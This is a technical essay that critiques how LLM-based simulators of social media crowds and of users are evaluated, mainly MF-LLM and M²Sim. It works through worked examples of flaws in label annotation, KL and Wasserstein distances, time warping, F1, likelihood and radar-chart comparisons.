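Suppose 100 users respond to a rumour. Sixty repost it, 15 ask whether it is true, 15 believe it and are angry, and 10 angrily call it false. One crude simulator reproduces the 60 reposts and has the other 40 users write "Shameful" with an angry emoji. A second has all 100 users write "Shameful". The table gives the total variation distance between the real and simulated labels for each simulator.

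| Dimension | 60 reposts, 40 × "Shameful" | 100 × "Shameful" |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Attitude | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | 0 | 0.60 |
| Stance | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Subjectivity | 0 | 0.60 |
| Intent | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Getting the reposts right lowers the average distance from 0.59 to 0.14 and improves six of the eight dimensions. The first simulator's comments still all make the same point about the event, with no sceptics and no questions, but it would look like a good overall match on an eight-axis chart.

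The effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let r be the share of reposts in both populations. The reposts carry the same labels on both sides and cancel out, which leaves

TV(all actions) = (1 − r) × TV(written comments)

on every dimension at once. With 60 per cent reposts, all eight distances shrink to 40 per cent of what they would be for the written comments alone. Among the 40 written comments, the first simulator's distance is about 0.63 on both rumour and belief.

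Scores for individual users have the same weakness. If the simulator assigns its 60 reposts at random, about 36 go to users who really did repost, and each match counts as a success on all eight dimensions. The repost rate is a real feature of a crowd, so matching it should count towards a simulator's score, but only once. A study could report the rate separately and score only the written comments.

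How much this matters depends on the event. Mi and colleagues print a sample of 15 real comments for the Liu Xiang rumour, and five are plain reposts, whereas retweets made up more than 80 per cent of HiSim's tweets. The dimensions also aren't exact copies of one another, since even rumour and belief, the closest pair, get somewhat different scores in MF-LLM's results.

### Questions, reposts and what people believe

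Construct validity, the degree to which a label measures what its name suggests, is hard to establish for questions. *EcoLANG* classes a request for evidence as "query" in stance and also counts it as disbelief. MF-LLM classes the same request as neutral in stance, but as "counter", "doubt" and "question" on three other dimensions. A simulator whose users ask too few questions therefore loses points on different dimensions under the two schemes, and the two studies' stance scores don't measure the same thing.

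A question does not always express doubt, either. One real user asked "Is this really how it happened?!" and added an angry emoji. This user may well have half believed the story already, since they would have had little reason to be angry if they thought nobody had moved the hurdles. The scheme has no class for undecided users, so the annotator must record either belief or doubt.

Reposts raise a bigger problem, because the user has written nothing to support the label "believe". People repost stories to mock them, to save them for later or to warn others. The label describes at most the belief that an action appears to express. To learn what a person actually believes, a researcher would need other means, such as asking them.

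Mi and colleagues report that a burst of "silent reposts" set off a widespread misperception in the Liu Xiang event, and that their simulation followed the real turning points better once they inserted such bursts. But their rules label every silent repost as "spread" and "believe", so a burst raises both curves whether or not anyone has changed their mind. The improvement is good evidence that the timing of reposts matters to the curves, but much weaker evidence about what people thought. A platform forecasting how far a rumour will travel may need only the reposts, but somebody testing whether a correction persuades people needs to know their beliefs.

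### How labelling errors change the gap

The paper's main text names GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, but a footnote gives the version as "o4-mini-2025-04-16", a different OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Anyone repeating the study would have to guess which model produced the labels.

Mi and colleagues say they compared several annotators, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and dedicated emotion classifiers, and chose GPT-4o-mini as a compromise between reliability and cost. They presented the work at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, but their July 2025 preprint gives neither the results of that comparison nor any rate of agreement with human labels. The nearest available check of GPT-4o-mini is in *EcoLANG*, where it was much less reliable on belief than on stance. That check is only a rough guide, because it used replies in Twitter threads and MF-LLM's comments are Chinese.

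Suppose an annotator wrongly labels 10 per cent of believing comments as "doubt" and misses half of the doubting ones. If 40 of 100 real users and 20 of 100 simulated users express doubt, the true distance is 0.20. The annotator finds 6 + 20 = 26 doubters among the real users and 8 + 10 = 18 among the simulated ones, so the measured distance is 0.08. If the error rates are the same for real and simulated text, labelling errors can shrink the distance between the totals but never widen it.

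The annotator may well miss real and simulated doubters at different rates, though. Real users often express doubt indirectly, as in "Paranoia kicking in again", while simulated ones tend to spell it out. Mi and colleagues tell the annotator to look for sarcasm when it judges attitude and for implied opposition when it judges stance, but give no such advice for belief or rumour. Suppose the annotator still misses half of the real doubters but only 10 per cent of the simulated ones. The next table applies these rates to two simulators, a faithful one with the right number of doubters and a credulous one with half as many.

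| Source of comments | True class | Number | Labelled "believe" | Labelled "doubt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | believe | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Real users | doubt | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Faithful simulator | believe | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Faithful simulator | doubt | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Credulous simulator | believe | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Credulous simulator | doubt | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The annotator labels 26 of the real users as doubters, compared with 42 in the faithful simulation and 26 in the credulous one. The measured distance from the real users is therefore 0.16 for the faithful simulator, whose true distance is 0, and 0 for the credulous simulator, whose true distance is 0.20. A researcher who used this score to choose between them would pick the less accurate simulator.

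A single agreement rate cannot rule this out. Human annotators would need to label samples of both real and simulated comments, and researchers would need to report the error rate for each. *EcoLANG*'s check covered only simulated cases, so even that study could not have detected the problem.

In one of MF-LLM's tests, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the simulated comments. If it was also the annotator, it was labelling its own text, which it may do more accurately than labelling real users' slang. This gave it no obvious advantage, since it had the worst KL divergence of the four models tested.

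### A crowd summary in the scoring categories

Mi and colleagues tell the model that writes the crowd summary to cover six subjects: whether users support or oppose the topic; their main viewpoints; their emotions and whether these are positive, negative or neutral; whether they repost or comment; how much they believe the story; and whether they are asking questions, giving opinions or passing on information. Five of the six closely match dimensions that the annotator later scores. Subjectivity is the only scored dimension with no clear counterpart in the summary.

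Each simulated user thus reads something close to a running tally of the labels, whereas real Weibo users read individual posts. A model could score well on the label totals by continuing the current mix, without predicting what each user would say.

Summarising the crowd in the test's categories makes the comparison with other methods harder to interpret. The other simulators get a few recent or popular comments, or none, so an advantage for MF-LLM could come from having a summary or from the categories it uses. The summary doesn't leak the answers. After the warm-up it describes simulated comments, so it contains no information about what the real crowd did next.

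Subjectivity offers a rough check because the summary does not cover it. MF-LLM's KL divergence is 58 per cent lower on stance than that of a simulator Mi and colleagues fine-tuned without any summary, but only 19 per cent lower on subjectivity. This difference fits the suspicion, but the reduction on sentiment, which the summary does cover, is also only 22 per cent. A cleaner test would have the model write the summary without these headings, or score the comments on dimensions the model was not given when it wrote the summary.

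### Finding the classes by clustering

A researcher can also derive the classes from the data. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, did this for people who talk to AI assistants. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection. For each one, they gave a simulated user the real user's goal and had it have a new conversation with an assistant.

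A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings, including how the user makes requests, reacts to answers and supplies background. A second model turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have vectors close together. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorted the vectors for real and simulated users together into 500 groups. The researchers treated each group as a class and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

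Every conversation belongs to one cluster, so a common behaviour counts once and reposts would no longer be credited multiple times. The method can also detect behaviour that nobody thought to list.

Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators and found that all of them were far from real users. For reference, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals, and got a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246. The best on writing, a small model called UserLM-8b, scored 0.411, even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Simulators came closest to real users in their requests and the background they gave, and did worse on style and the function of each message. The tests of HiSim and MF-LLM lack this kind of comparison, so nobody knows how far apart two real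 crowds would be on them.

Fifteen people tested the clusters by looking at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picking the odd one out. They were right 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The ranking of simulators also changed little with a different clustering algorithm or with any number of clusters from 50 to 2,000. The participants read only the descriptions, not the conversations, so their answers support the claim that the clusters group similar descriptions but don't show whether the descriptions are accurate.

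When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations, or only the users' messages, all the simulators appeared close to real users. They attribute this to shared subject matter and wording, which is plausible because each pair of conversations starts from the same goal. The large gap between simulated and real users appears only after a language model has described the behaviour, so the annotator problem also arises at this earlier stage. That model, Qwen3.5-122B, was also one of the simulators under test and played the assistant.

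The method measures only how closely simulated users match real ones as a population. Every simulated conversation has a real counterpart with the same goal, but the score doesn't use that pairing. Mehri and colleagues found that pooling the conversations of two complementary simulators brought the distribution closer to that of real users than either simulator did alone, even though pooling leaves each conversation unchanged and so makes no simulated user more accurate.

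### Labels for what a message does

Labels for the function of a message, which linguists call dialogue acts, are closer to MF-LLM's intent dimension. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of them for the messages people send while working with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games: initial request, refine, report a bug, add a subtask, ask for clarification, proceed, switch task, social remark, provide information, and other. Its annotator sees up to eight preceding messages and can choose "other" when nothing fits, while MF-LLM's annotator can do neither.

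With p(a) for the share of messages that perform act a, the score is the overlap between the two distributions:

S = 100 × Σ min(p_real(a), p_sim(a))

This is 100 × (1 − TV), so it has all the properties of total variation. Zhou and colleagues leave out the opening request because the simulator copies it from the real session, so it would always match. Excluding plain reposts would serve the same purpose in MF-LLM.

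The study's main contribution is a test of the scores. The researchers deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether each score fell. In one version, the simulated user stated every requirement in the first two messages instead of bringing them up as the work went on. The dialogue-act score ranked an undamaged population above a damaged one 96 per cent of the time when all the sessions had this defect, but only 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, when a tenth of them had it.

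Two other defects were harder to detect. When simulated users approved broken work in every session, the score separated the damaged populations from the undamaged ones perfectly. When they did so in 10 to 50 per cent of sessions, it ranked the damaged populations slightly above the undamaged ones. Cutting sessions short improved the dialogue-act score. The undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real users do, so removing the later ones brought its mix of acts closer to the real mix, even though its users now left before inspecting the work.

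These ten acts could not be used on Weibo unchanged, because they don't cover belief or stance. The score's limits apply there too. Because of those limits, Zhou and colleagues also compare each simulated session with the session of the real user it represents, checking whether the simulated user keeps the same goal, requirements and manner. Their population score averages the dialogue acts with three other measures, such as message length and reactions to errors. On 351 real sessions, MIMESIS-9B and the simulator from the τ²-bench benchmark both scored 82 for the population, but 61 and 74 respectively for individual sessions. The researchers' own simulator, running on the model Terra, had the best individual score, 84, but scored only 73 for the population.

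One of their examples shows that a simulated user can perform much the same dialogue acts as a real user while departing from that user's goal. The real user wanted to start a YouTube channel, rejected the agent's first idea, chose alternate history as the subject, settled on a name and asked for a logo. The simulated user went through the same steps, which would receive much the same dialogue act labels, but chose internet mysteries as the subject. The session received full marks for keeping to the user's goal on two scores from earlier evaluation methods, while the judge that Zhou and colleagues used recorded a major departure from it.

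## MF-LLM's scores: distances and F1 computed from the labels

Once the annotator has labelled every comment, Mi and colleagues turn the labels into scores 16 comments at a time. At each step in an event, they take the 16 users nearest to that point in the thread and work out what share of the real comments falls into each class. They do the same for the simulated comments. Suppose 12 of the 16 real comments express belief in a rumour and 4 express doubt, while the simulated comments split 14 to 2. The KL divergence from real to simulated is then

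0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.875) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.125) = 0.058

The window moves through the thread, and the reported figure is the average over all steps. The Wasserstein distance is averaged in the same way. The study also reports macro F1, micro F1, dynamic time warping and negative log-likelihood. Dynamic time warping compares the real and simulated curves, such as the rise and fall of doubt, over a whole event. Negative log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts the exact words of the real comments, so it doesn't use the labels. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* later reused all six scores on longer events.

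The results for each dimension are averages over 14 events. If the window moves one user at a time, neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 comments, and the 250 simulated users in an event fill only about 16 non-overlapping windows. The tables include no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether a small difference between two simulators would hold for other events.

### Where the 47 per cent comes from

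Mi and colleagues compare MF-LLM with four simpler simulators, which they call State, Recent, Popular and SFT. State gives the language model only the topic and the user's profile. Recent adds the latest comments by other users, and Popular adds the most popular ones. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on real pairs of profiles and comments but doesn't show it what other users wrote.

MF-LLM adds the running summary of the crowd and fine-tunes two models. The researchers train the first to write a summary that keeps what helps predict the next real comments and drops the rest, an idea known as the information bottleneck. They train the second, which simulates the users, to predict the real comments from the profile and the summary. In the main experiments, both are versions of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model.

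The study's headline result is a 47 per cent reduction in KL divergence compared with the profile-only simulator. The other scores for the same two simulators improve much less, apart from the likelihood:

| Score | Profile only | MF-LLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.966 | 0.512 | 47% lower |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.068 | 0.062 | 9% lower |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.166 | 0.138 | 17% lower |
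| Macro F1 | 0.463 | 0.495 | 7% higher |
| Micro F1 | 0.823 | 0.846 | 3% higher |
| Negative log-likelihood | 4.138 | 2.809 | 32% lower |

Part of the 47 per cent reduction comes from fine-tuning, which the profile-only simulator did not receive. Without fine-tuning, MF-LLM's reduction is 33 per cent. In a separate experiment, KL divergence was 1.05 with neither the summary nor fine-tuning, 0.75 with fine-tuning alone, 0.62 with the summary alone and 0.48 with both. The summary therefore helps more than fine-tuning, and MF-LLM's KL divergence is 36 per cent lower than that of a simulator with fine-tuning alone.

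The summary also helps some models more than others. Without fine-tuning, it lowered KL divergence by 61 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 12 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.

The next table gives the scores for stance, belief and subjectivity.

| Dimension | Simulator | KL | Wasserstein | Time warping | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | Profile only | 2.209 | 0.086 | 0.309 | 0.438 | 0.748 |
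| Stance | Fine-tuned, no summary | 1.060 | 0.077 | 0.249 | 0.478 | 0.787 |
| Stance | MF-LLM | 0.449 | 0.078 | 0.234 | 0.508 | 0.791 |
| Belief | Profile only | 1.289 | 0.116 | 0.228 | 0.470 | 0.794 |
| Belief | Fine-tuned, no summary | 1.018 | 0.106 | 0.169 | 0.493 | 0.810 |
| Belief | MF-LLM | 0.443 | 0.081 | 0.135 | 0.527 | 0.850 |
| Subjectivity | Profile only | 0.235 | 0.088 | 0.205 | 0.548 | 0.786 |
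| Subjectivity | Fine-tuned, no summary | 0.110 | 0.076 | 0.133 | 0.568 | 0.829 |
| Subjectivity | MF-LLM | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.103 | 0.575 | 0.848 |

On intent, the profile-only simulator had a KL divergence of 0.68 and a micro F1 of 0.77. Showing it other people's comments, whether recent or popular, lowered micro F1 to 0.72. So seeing more of the thread doesn't automatically help a simulator, and whatever MF-LLM gains from its summary isn't simply due to having more context.

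In the stance rows, MF-LLM's KL divergence is less than half that of the fine-tuned simulator, but their Wasserstein distances and micro F1 scores are almost equal. The large gap in KL divergence is probably due to how that measure treats empty classes.

### What an empty class costs

In a window of only 16 comments, the simulator often leaves a class empty, and the program then has to replace the zero with a small constant to get a finite KL divergence. Suppose one real comment in a window expresses doubt and no simulated one does. The term for doubt is 0.0625 × ln(0.0625 / constant), which depends heavily on the constant:

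| Constant that replaces zero | Contribution of one missed comment |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 0.000001 | 0.69 |
| 0.0000000001 | 1.27 |

Mi and colleagues don't state their constant, and the preprint promises the code only after the final draft. Their results do put a limit on it, though. Call the constant ε. In any window,

KL ≤ TV × ln(1/ε)

because the worst case is that all the misplaced comments belong in classes the simulator left empty. Total variation (TV) in turn cannot exceed 1 − micro F1. The most informative result is that of GPT-4o-mini with recent comments, which had a KL divergence of 6.728 and a micro F1 of 0.625. This gives 6.728 ≤ 0.375 × ln(1/ε), so ε is at most about 0.00000002, assuming natural logarithms and averages over the same windows. A single missed comment therefore costs at least 0.95.

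That is about equal to the profile-only simulator's average of 0.966. MF-LLM's 47 per cent reduction is 0.454, so a simulator could achieve it if, in about half the windows, it added one comment to a class it would otherwise leave empty.

The improvement is still real, since a simulated crowd with no doubters is a poor copy of one that has a few. But the score depends far more on whether a small class appears at all than on its size. In a window with 4 real doubters and a constant of one in ten billion, the KL divergence is 5.19 if the simulator produces no doubters, 0.18 if it produces one, and 0 if it produces all four, so the first doubter lowers the divergence almost thirty times as much as the other three together.

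The penalty is so large that a few windows can dominate an average, which may be why the averages for some topics are so high. For events about culture, Mi and colleagues report a fall from 2.88 to 0.61. Two or three missed comments per window could account for that difference.

The same effect enlarges the gap between language models. Mi and colleagues found that small models simulated crowds better than larger ones, which they attribute to the larger models' repetitive replies. With profiles only, GPT-4o-mini's KL divergence was 4.3 times that of the small Qwen2 model, but its Wasserstein distance was only 1.9 times as large. The small model did better on both measures and on micro F1 (0.82 against 0.65).

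Sometimes the scores rank simulators differently. When the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 recent comments as well as profiles, its KL divergence worsened from 1.15 to 1.35. But its Wasserstein distance and time-warping score improved, and its micro F1 rose slightly, from 0.773 to 0.780. A simulator would show this pattern if it matched a few more labels overall but left small classes empty more often.

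### Two samples from the same crowd

Even a simulator that has learned the true distribution would not score 0, because 16 comments are a small sample. If two windows of n comments come from the same population, the KL divergence between them is on average roughly

(K − 1) / n

where K is the number of common classes. For two classes and 16 comments this gives 1/16, or 0.0625. MF-LLM's KL divergence on subjectivity is 0.089, so about two thirds of it may be sampling noise.

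Noise of this size also makes differences between simulators look smaller. On subjectivity, the fine-tuned simulator without a summary scores 0.110, and MF-LLM is 19 per cent better. Subtracting 0.0625 for noise from both scores leaves about 0.047 and 0.027, which makes MF-LLM over 40 per cent better. The subtraction is crude, but it shows that a modest percentage may understate an improvement when most of the score is noise.

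The approximation fails for rare classes, because empty classes then contribute most of the divergence. Suppose one user in ten doubts a story, and a simulator draws its comments from exactly that distribution. About 19 per cent of its windows will contain no doubter, although the real window usually will. The binomial probabilities give an expected KL divergence of 0.12 if the constant is 0.001, 0.25 if it is one in a million, and 0.42 if it is one in ten billion. MF-LLM's score on belief is 0.44. If about one user in ten was a doubter in the test events and the constant was about one in ten billion, MF-LLM did about as well on belief as random draws from the true distribution would.

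A simulator can score below these figures by giving every user the right class, which matches the real window exactly, however small the window is. It can also do so by keeping its class shares steady instead of drawing each comment at random. A simulator that produces exactly 2 doubters in every window has an expected KL divergence of only 0.04, whatever the constant, even though it has no information about which users doubt. A low score is therefore not in itself evidence that a simulator has any information about individuals. Researchers could still estimate what random draws would score by comparing the odd-numbered comments in the real thread with the even-numbered ones.

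### Distances between emotions

Wasserstein distance avoids the problem of empty classes but requires a distance between every pair of classes. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) applies it to opinions recorded as numbers, which already have distances between them, and measures the error for each simulated user separately. MF-LLM's six emotions have no natural order, and Mi and colleagues don't say what distances they used.

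MF-LLM's figures give reason to doubt that its Wasserstein distance measures what the name suggests. For the profile-only simulator, sentiment is the worst dimension on KL divergence (3.62) and micro F1 (0.70), but the best on Wasserstein distance (0.062). The distance also falls as the number of classes rises, from 0.088–0.116 on the four dimensions with two classes to 0.077–0.086 on the three with three classes and 0.062 on sentiment, which has six.

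If different classes were at least one step apart, every misplaced comment would have to move at least one step, so the Wasserstein distance would be at least as large as total variation. Total variation on sentiment would then be at most 0.062. With total variation that small, the inequality for empty classes implies that a KL divergence of 3.62 would require a constant below 10⁻²⁵, far smaller than programmers normally choose. So either the classes were less than a step apart, or the program computed something else.

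A known programming mistake would produce figures like these. The Wasserstein function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, takes a list of positions and an optional list of weights for each distribution. If it is given only the two lists of class shares, it treats the shares as positions and in effect compares them in order of size, ignoring which share belongs to which class. A real crowd that is half angry and half calm would then have a distance of 0 from a simulated crowd that is half happy and half sad. Dividing an ordinary distance by the number of classes would also make the figures fall in this way, so finding out what happened would require checking the code.

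Readers can't tell whether a distance of 0.06 is small without knowing the scale. *IntervenSim* (2026), another social network simulation, gives a Wasserstein distance below 0.15 as a rule of thumb for high fidelity in engagement behaviour. Every simulator in the MF-LLM study would meet that threshold, including GPT-4o-mini with recent comments, which has a distance of 0.145 and a KL divergence of 6.7.

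### Late peaks

KL and Wasserstein compare the two crowds at the same moment. A simulation in which anger peaks at the right height but slightly late loses points twice, once when the real crowd is angry and the simulated one is still calm, and again when the simulated anger arrives. Dynamic time warping is more lenient because it can stretch either curve before comparing them. With r_i for the real share of a class at step i and s_j for the simulated share at step j, the algorithm fills in a table of costs:

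D(i, j) = |r_i − s_j| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1))

The minimum gives the smallest total distance over all the ways of reaching this pair of steps, so one step on either curve can match several on the other. The last entry in the table is the total distance for the full alignment. Programs often divide it by the number of steps, which would explain why the MF-LLM scores are all below 1.

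Suppose the real share of doubt over five steps is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, and the simulated share is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1. Comparing them step by step gives a total difference of 0.8. Time warping gives 0, because it matches one peak with the other and stretches the flat parts to fit. If the simulated peak reached only 0.3, time warping would give 0.2, because it still counts differences in height.

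This leniency obscures one of MF-LLM's best results. In the debate about delaying retirement, real anger peaked at around step 140. MF-LLM's peak came within three steps of that, whereas the simulator with popular comments and the fine-tuned one peaked more than 20 steps late. Unrestricted time warping can align a peak that is 20 steps off as easily as one that is three steps off, so MF-LLM's better timing doesn't improve its score. Researchers can limit how far the algorithm may stretch the curves, so that long delays worsen the score.

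Mi and colleagues propose using the simulator to decide when to intervene against a rumour. In their example, the model forecasts a rise in the rumour at step 34. They simulate an intervention at that point, find that the rumour later rebounds, and add a second intervention at step 80. Someone using forecasts this way would want to know how late the simulated peaks are, and the number of steps between the real and simulated peaks would be more useful for that than a time-warping score.

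### F1 on a lopsided dimension

On the rumour dimension, the profile-only simulator has a micro F1 of 0.84 but a macro F1 of 0.37. Class imbalance explains much of the gap, since the catch-all class "spread" is usually much larger than "counter". Suppose "spread" covers 84 of 100 real comments and the simulator makes every user spread the rumour. Micro F1 is then 0.84. The F1 score is 2 × 84 / (100 + 84) = 0.91 for "spread" and 0 for "counter", so macro F1, their average, is 0.46.

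Imbalance can't explain a macro F1 as low as 0.37, however. A class's F1 score is always at least the number of correct comments in that class divided by the number of all comments. Added up over the classes, those fractions equal micro F1. With K classes, therefore,

macro F1 ≥ micro F1 / K

With two classes and a micro F1 of 0.84, macro F1 must be at least 0.42. On this dimension, the simulators with recent comments, popular comments and fine-tuning also have macro F1 scores below their minimums.

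The most likely explanation is that the scoring program used a third class. The annotator's instructions list only "spread" and "counter", but Mi and colleagues sort the generated comments into rumour-spreading, countering and neutral when they discuss them. If the program included a neutral class that the annotator never assigned, that class's F1 would always be 0, and even a perfect simulator would have a macro F1 of 0.67. The comparison between simulators could still be fair, since the extra class would lower all their scores in the same way, but the absolute values would mean little.

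A larger uncertainty is whether the program pairs each simulated user with the real user whose profile it received, as an F1 score normally requires. Mi and colleagues say only that the F1 scores measure classification accuracy "over generated action sets", which could also mean comparing the number of comments in each class, regardless of who wrote them.

Suppose 12 of 16 real users believe a story and 4 doubt it, and the simulator produces the same counts but with four different users as the doubters. If the program compares labels user by user, 8 of 16 match and micro F1 is 0.5. If it compares only the counts, all 16 match and micro F1 is 1. Micro F1 would then equal 1 − TV, the same overlap that Zhou and colleagues use for dialogue acts, and would not measure whether the simulator gives individual users the right labels.

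Even if the program does pair users, a score of 0.84 on rumour is weak evidence that the simulator can predict individual users' labels. If 91 per cent of both the real and the simulated comments are "spread", assigning the simulated labels to users at random would already score 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.84 on average. The same may be true of MF-LLM's scores of 0.85 on belief and subjectivity, but checking would require the class counts for those events and the pairing rule.

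### Better predictions of words, worse crowds

Negative log-likelihood is the one score in the study that certainly compares a model with what each real user wrote. The researchers give the model the user's information and the real comment, and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a comment of L tokens,

NLL = −(1/L) Σ ln p(token k | earlier tokens, user's information)

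MF-LLM's score also depends on the summary that its model receives as part of its input. Lower values are better. The score needs no annotator, so the labelling errors that affect the other five scores can't distort it. But it needs the model's probabilities, and the results table has no likelihood for GPT-4o-mini or for the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study.

In the experiment that tests MF-LLM's parts, the simulator fine-tuned without a summary has the best likelihood but a much worse KL divergence than MF-LLM:

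| Simulator | NLL | KL divergence | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no summary | 2.42 | 0.75 | 0.816 |
| MF-LLM | 2.90 | 0.48 | 0.830 |

If the score is an average per token, the fine-tuned simulator gives tokens written by real users a typical probability of 8.9 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for MF-LLM. That is a substantial lead in predicting what real users write, but the fine-tuned simulator's crowds are less like the real ones than MF-LLM's are.

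Much of the likelihood comes from details that don't affect any label, such as the usual wording of a repost, punctuation or account names. Suppose a comment has 20 tokens and only one of them determines whether it expresses belief or doubt. Model X gives each of the other 19 tokens a log-probability 0.1 higher than model Y does, for a total lead of 1.9. The deciding token is "fake", which expresses doubt, and X gives it a probability of 10 per cent while Y gives it 50 per cent. This reduces X's lead by ln 5 ≈ 1.6, so X still has the higher likelihood on the comment. But when the models generate comments in this situation, X produces doubters only a fifth as often as Y.

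The two scores also come from different tests. Likelihood measures a single step, because the model always continues a real comment. In a rollout, MF-LLM's summary lets later users respond to a change of mood. A simulator given only the topic and profiles has no information about such a change, which could explain why that simulator was late to the peak of anger about retirement.

Mi and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that MF-LLM has a harder task because it must fit each comment to the state of the crowd. They say this constraint slightly raises the "irreducible cross-entropy", the part of the prediction error that even an ideal model could not remove, but prevents overfitting and keeps the simulation consistent over time.

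The first half of this argument is mistaken. Extra information can't raise the irreducible error on average, because an ideal model could ignore it. MF-LLM's higher loss must come from the actual models or their training. For example, a 200-word summary may interfere with the small Qwen2 model's predictions, or the model may have been trained less effectively on the comments themselves. The second half is more plausible. The results show that a model can predict words less accurately and still produce a more realistic crowd, but they don't show that overfitting is the reason.

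The mismatch matters for anyone training a simulator, because likelihood is the usual training objective. Mi and colleagues use it to train both the fine-tuned simulator and MF-LLM's simulated users. Someone who chose between the two simulators by their likelihood on test data would pick the one with less realistic crowds.

### Why the area of a radar chart misleads

To summarise their results, Mi and colleagues use a radar chart, which draws each simulator as a polygon with its scores marked along spokes. They invert the distances so that larger is always better, and interpret MF-LLM's larger area as higher fidelity. With scores r₁ to r_n on n evenly spaced spokes, the area is

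A = ½ sin(2π/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + r_n r₁)

The chart's area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores, so it depends on the order of the spokes. Suppose a simulator scores 1 on four dimensions and 0.5 on the other four. The sum is 4.75 if the high scores are next to one another and 4 if high and low scores alternate, so the first arrangement has a 19 per cent larger area. A second simulator that scores 0.75 on all eight dimensions has the same average score, but its sum is 4.5 in any order. It looks worse than the first simulator in the first arrangement and better in the second.

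Area also exaggerates differences, because it grows with the square of the scores. A simulator that scores 20 per cent higher on every spoke has a polygon 44 per cent larger. How the researchers rescale the distances also determines how far apart two simulators appear on a spoke.

A method can have a larger polygon and still do worse on individual scores. The fine-tuned simulator has a lower Wasserstein distance than MF-LLM on sentiment (0.050 against 0.055) and on stance (by less than 0.001), and a better likelihood throughout. Yet according to the caption of the table behind these results, MF-LLM consistently performs best.

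## M²Sim: the same scores on longer events and opinion reversals

MF-LLM's label scores cover only the first 300 users, but many online discussions run for thousands of comments. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, whose authors include Mi, presents a simulator for these longer discussions and tests it with MF-LLM's eight dimensions and six scores. The paper uses two names for the simulator, M²Sim and MF-MDP.

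M²Sim keeps MF-LLM's written summary of the crowd and adds the shares of users who are positive, neutral and negative about the topic, because a phrase such as "the crowd is cooling down" could describe many different crowds. A small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, predicts these shares at each step from the earlier shares, the summary, the active users' profiles and any news. Each simulated user then receives the shares and a personal state, which is positive, neutral or negative.

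The paper presents these personal states as a major advance on MF-LLM. But M²Sim doesn't model how each person's state develops. At each step, it draws every user's state independently from the predicted shares. If the Transformer predicts that 60 per cent are negative, about 60 of 100 users will be negative, and only their profiles can help M²Sim pick the right 60.

The researchers also offer a mathematical argument for why MF-LLM should fail on long events. Suppose simulated users lean slightly towards the largest camp, so that its share of new comments exceeds its current share by at least η on average, and that the summary understates this share by at most ε. Once the news stops, the camp's share m then grows at each step by

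expected change in m ≥ η − ε

With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.002, a camp of 55 per cent would reach 95 per cent in 50 steps. This conformity is an unmeasured assumption, and it must fail near 100 per cent, where the camp has no room to grow. Users who see exact shares instead of a text summary could conform just as much, so any fix has to come from the training.

### Training on the future crowd

Ordinary training would ask the Transformer only for the next step. The M²Sim researchers also start it from the real shares at step t, let it run on its own predictions for K steps, and penalise its distance from what really happened:

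loss = Σ KL(real shares at t + k, predicted shares at t + k), for k = 1 to K

M²Sim uses a similar method to train the language model that plays the users, looking 30 steps ahead. Randomly switching off parts of the network produces four variants of the model, each of which proposes an action. The Transformer then estimates how each action would affect the crowd. A second part of the loss rewards the model for predicting the words of the real comments.

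According to the paper, variants that lead to the wrong future count for less in training. But the formula in its appendix gives a variant more weight the larger its error, apparently because a minus sign is missing. The code would show which version the researchers ran.

### Three test settings

The short test covers the default 300 steps of Weibo events that last more than 1,000 steps, and the long test covers such events in full. For the third test, the researchers collected opinion reversals from Weibo and the video platform Douyin. In one, an unlikely finalist in a mathematics competition won wide admiration until officials found that the rules had been broken. These events last up to 40,000 steps.

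| Test | Simulator | KL | Wasserstein | Time warping | Macro F1 | Micro F1 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | Profile only | 0.110 | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.581 | 0.695 | 4.07 |
| 300 steps | MF-LLM | 0.049 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.586 | 0.698 | 3.93 |
| 300 steps | M²Sim | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.590 | 0.708 | 3.92 |
| Full length | Profile only | 1.830 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.562 | 4.61 |
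| Full length | MF-LLM | 1.249 | 0.325 | 0.289 | 0.464 | 0.615 | 3.92 |
| Full length | M²Sim | 0.309 | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.481 | 0.639 | 3.77 |
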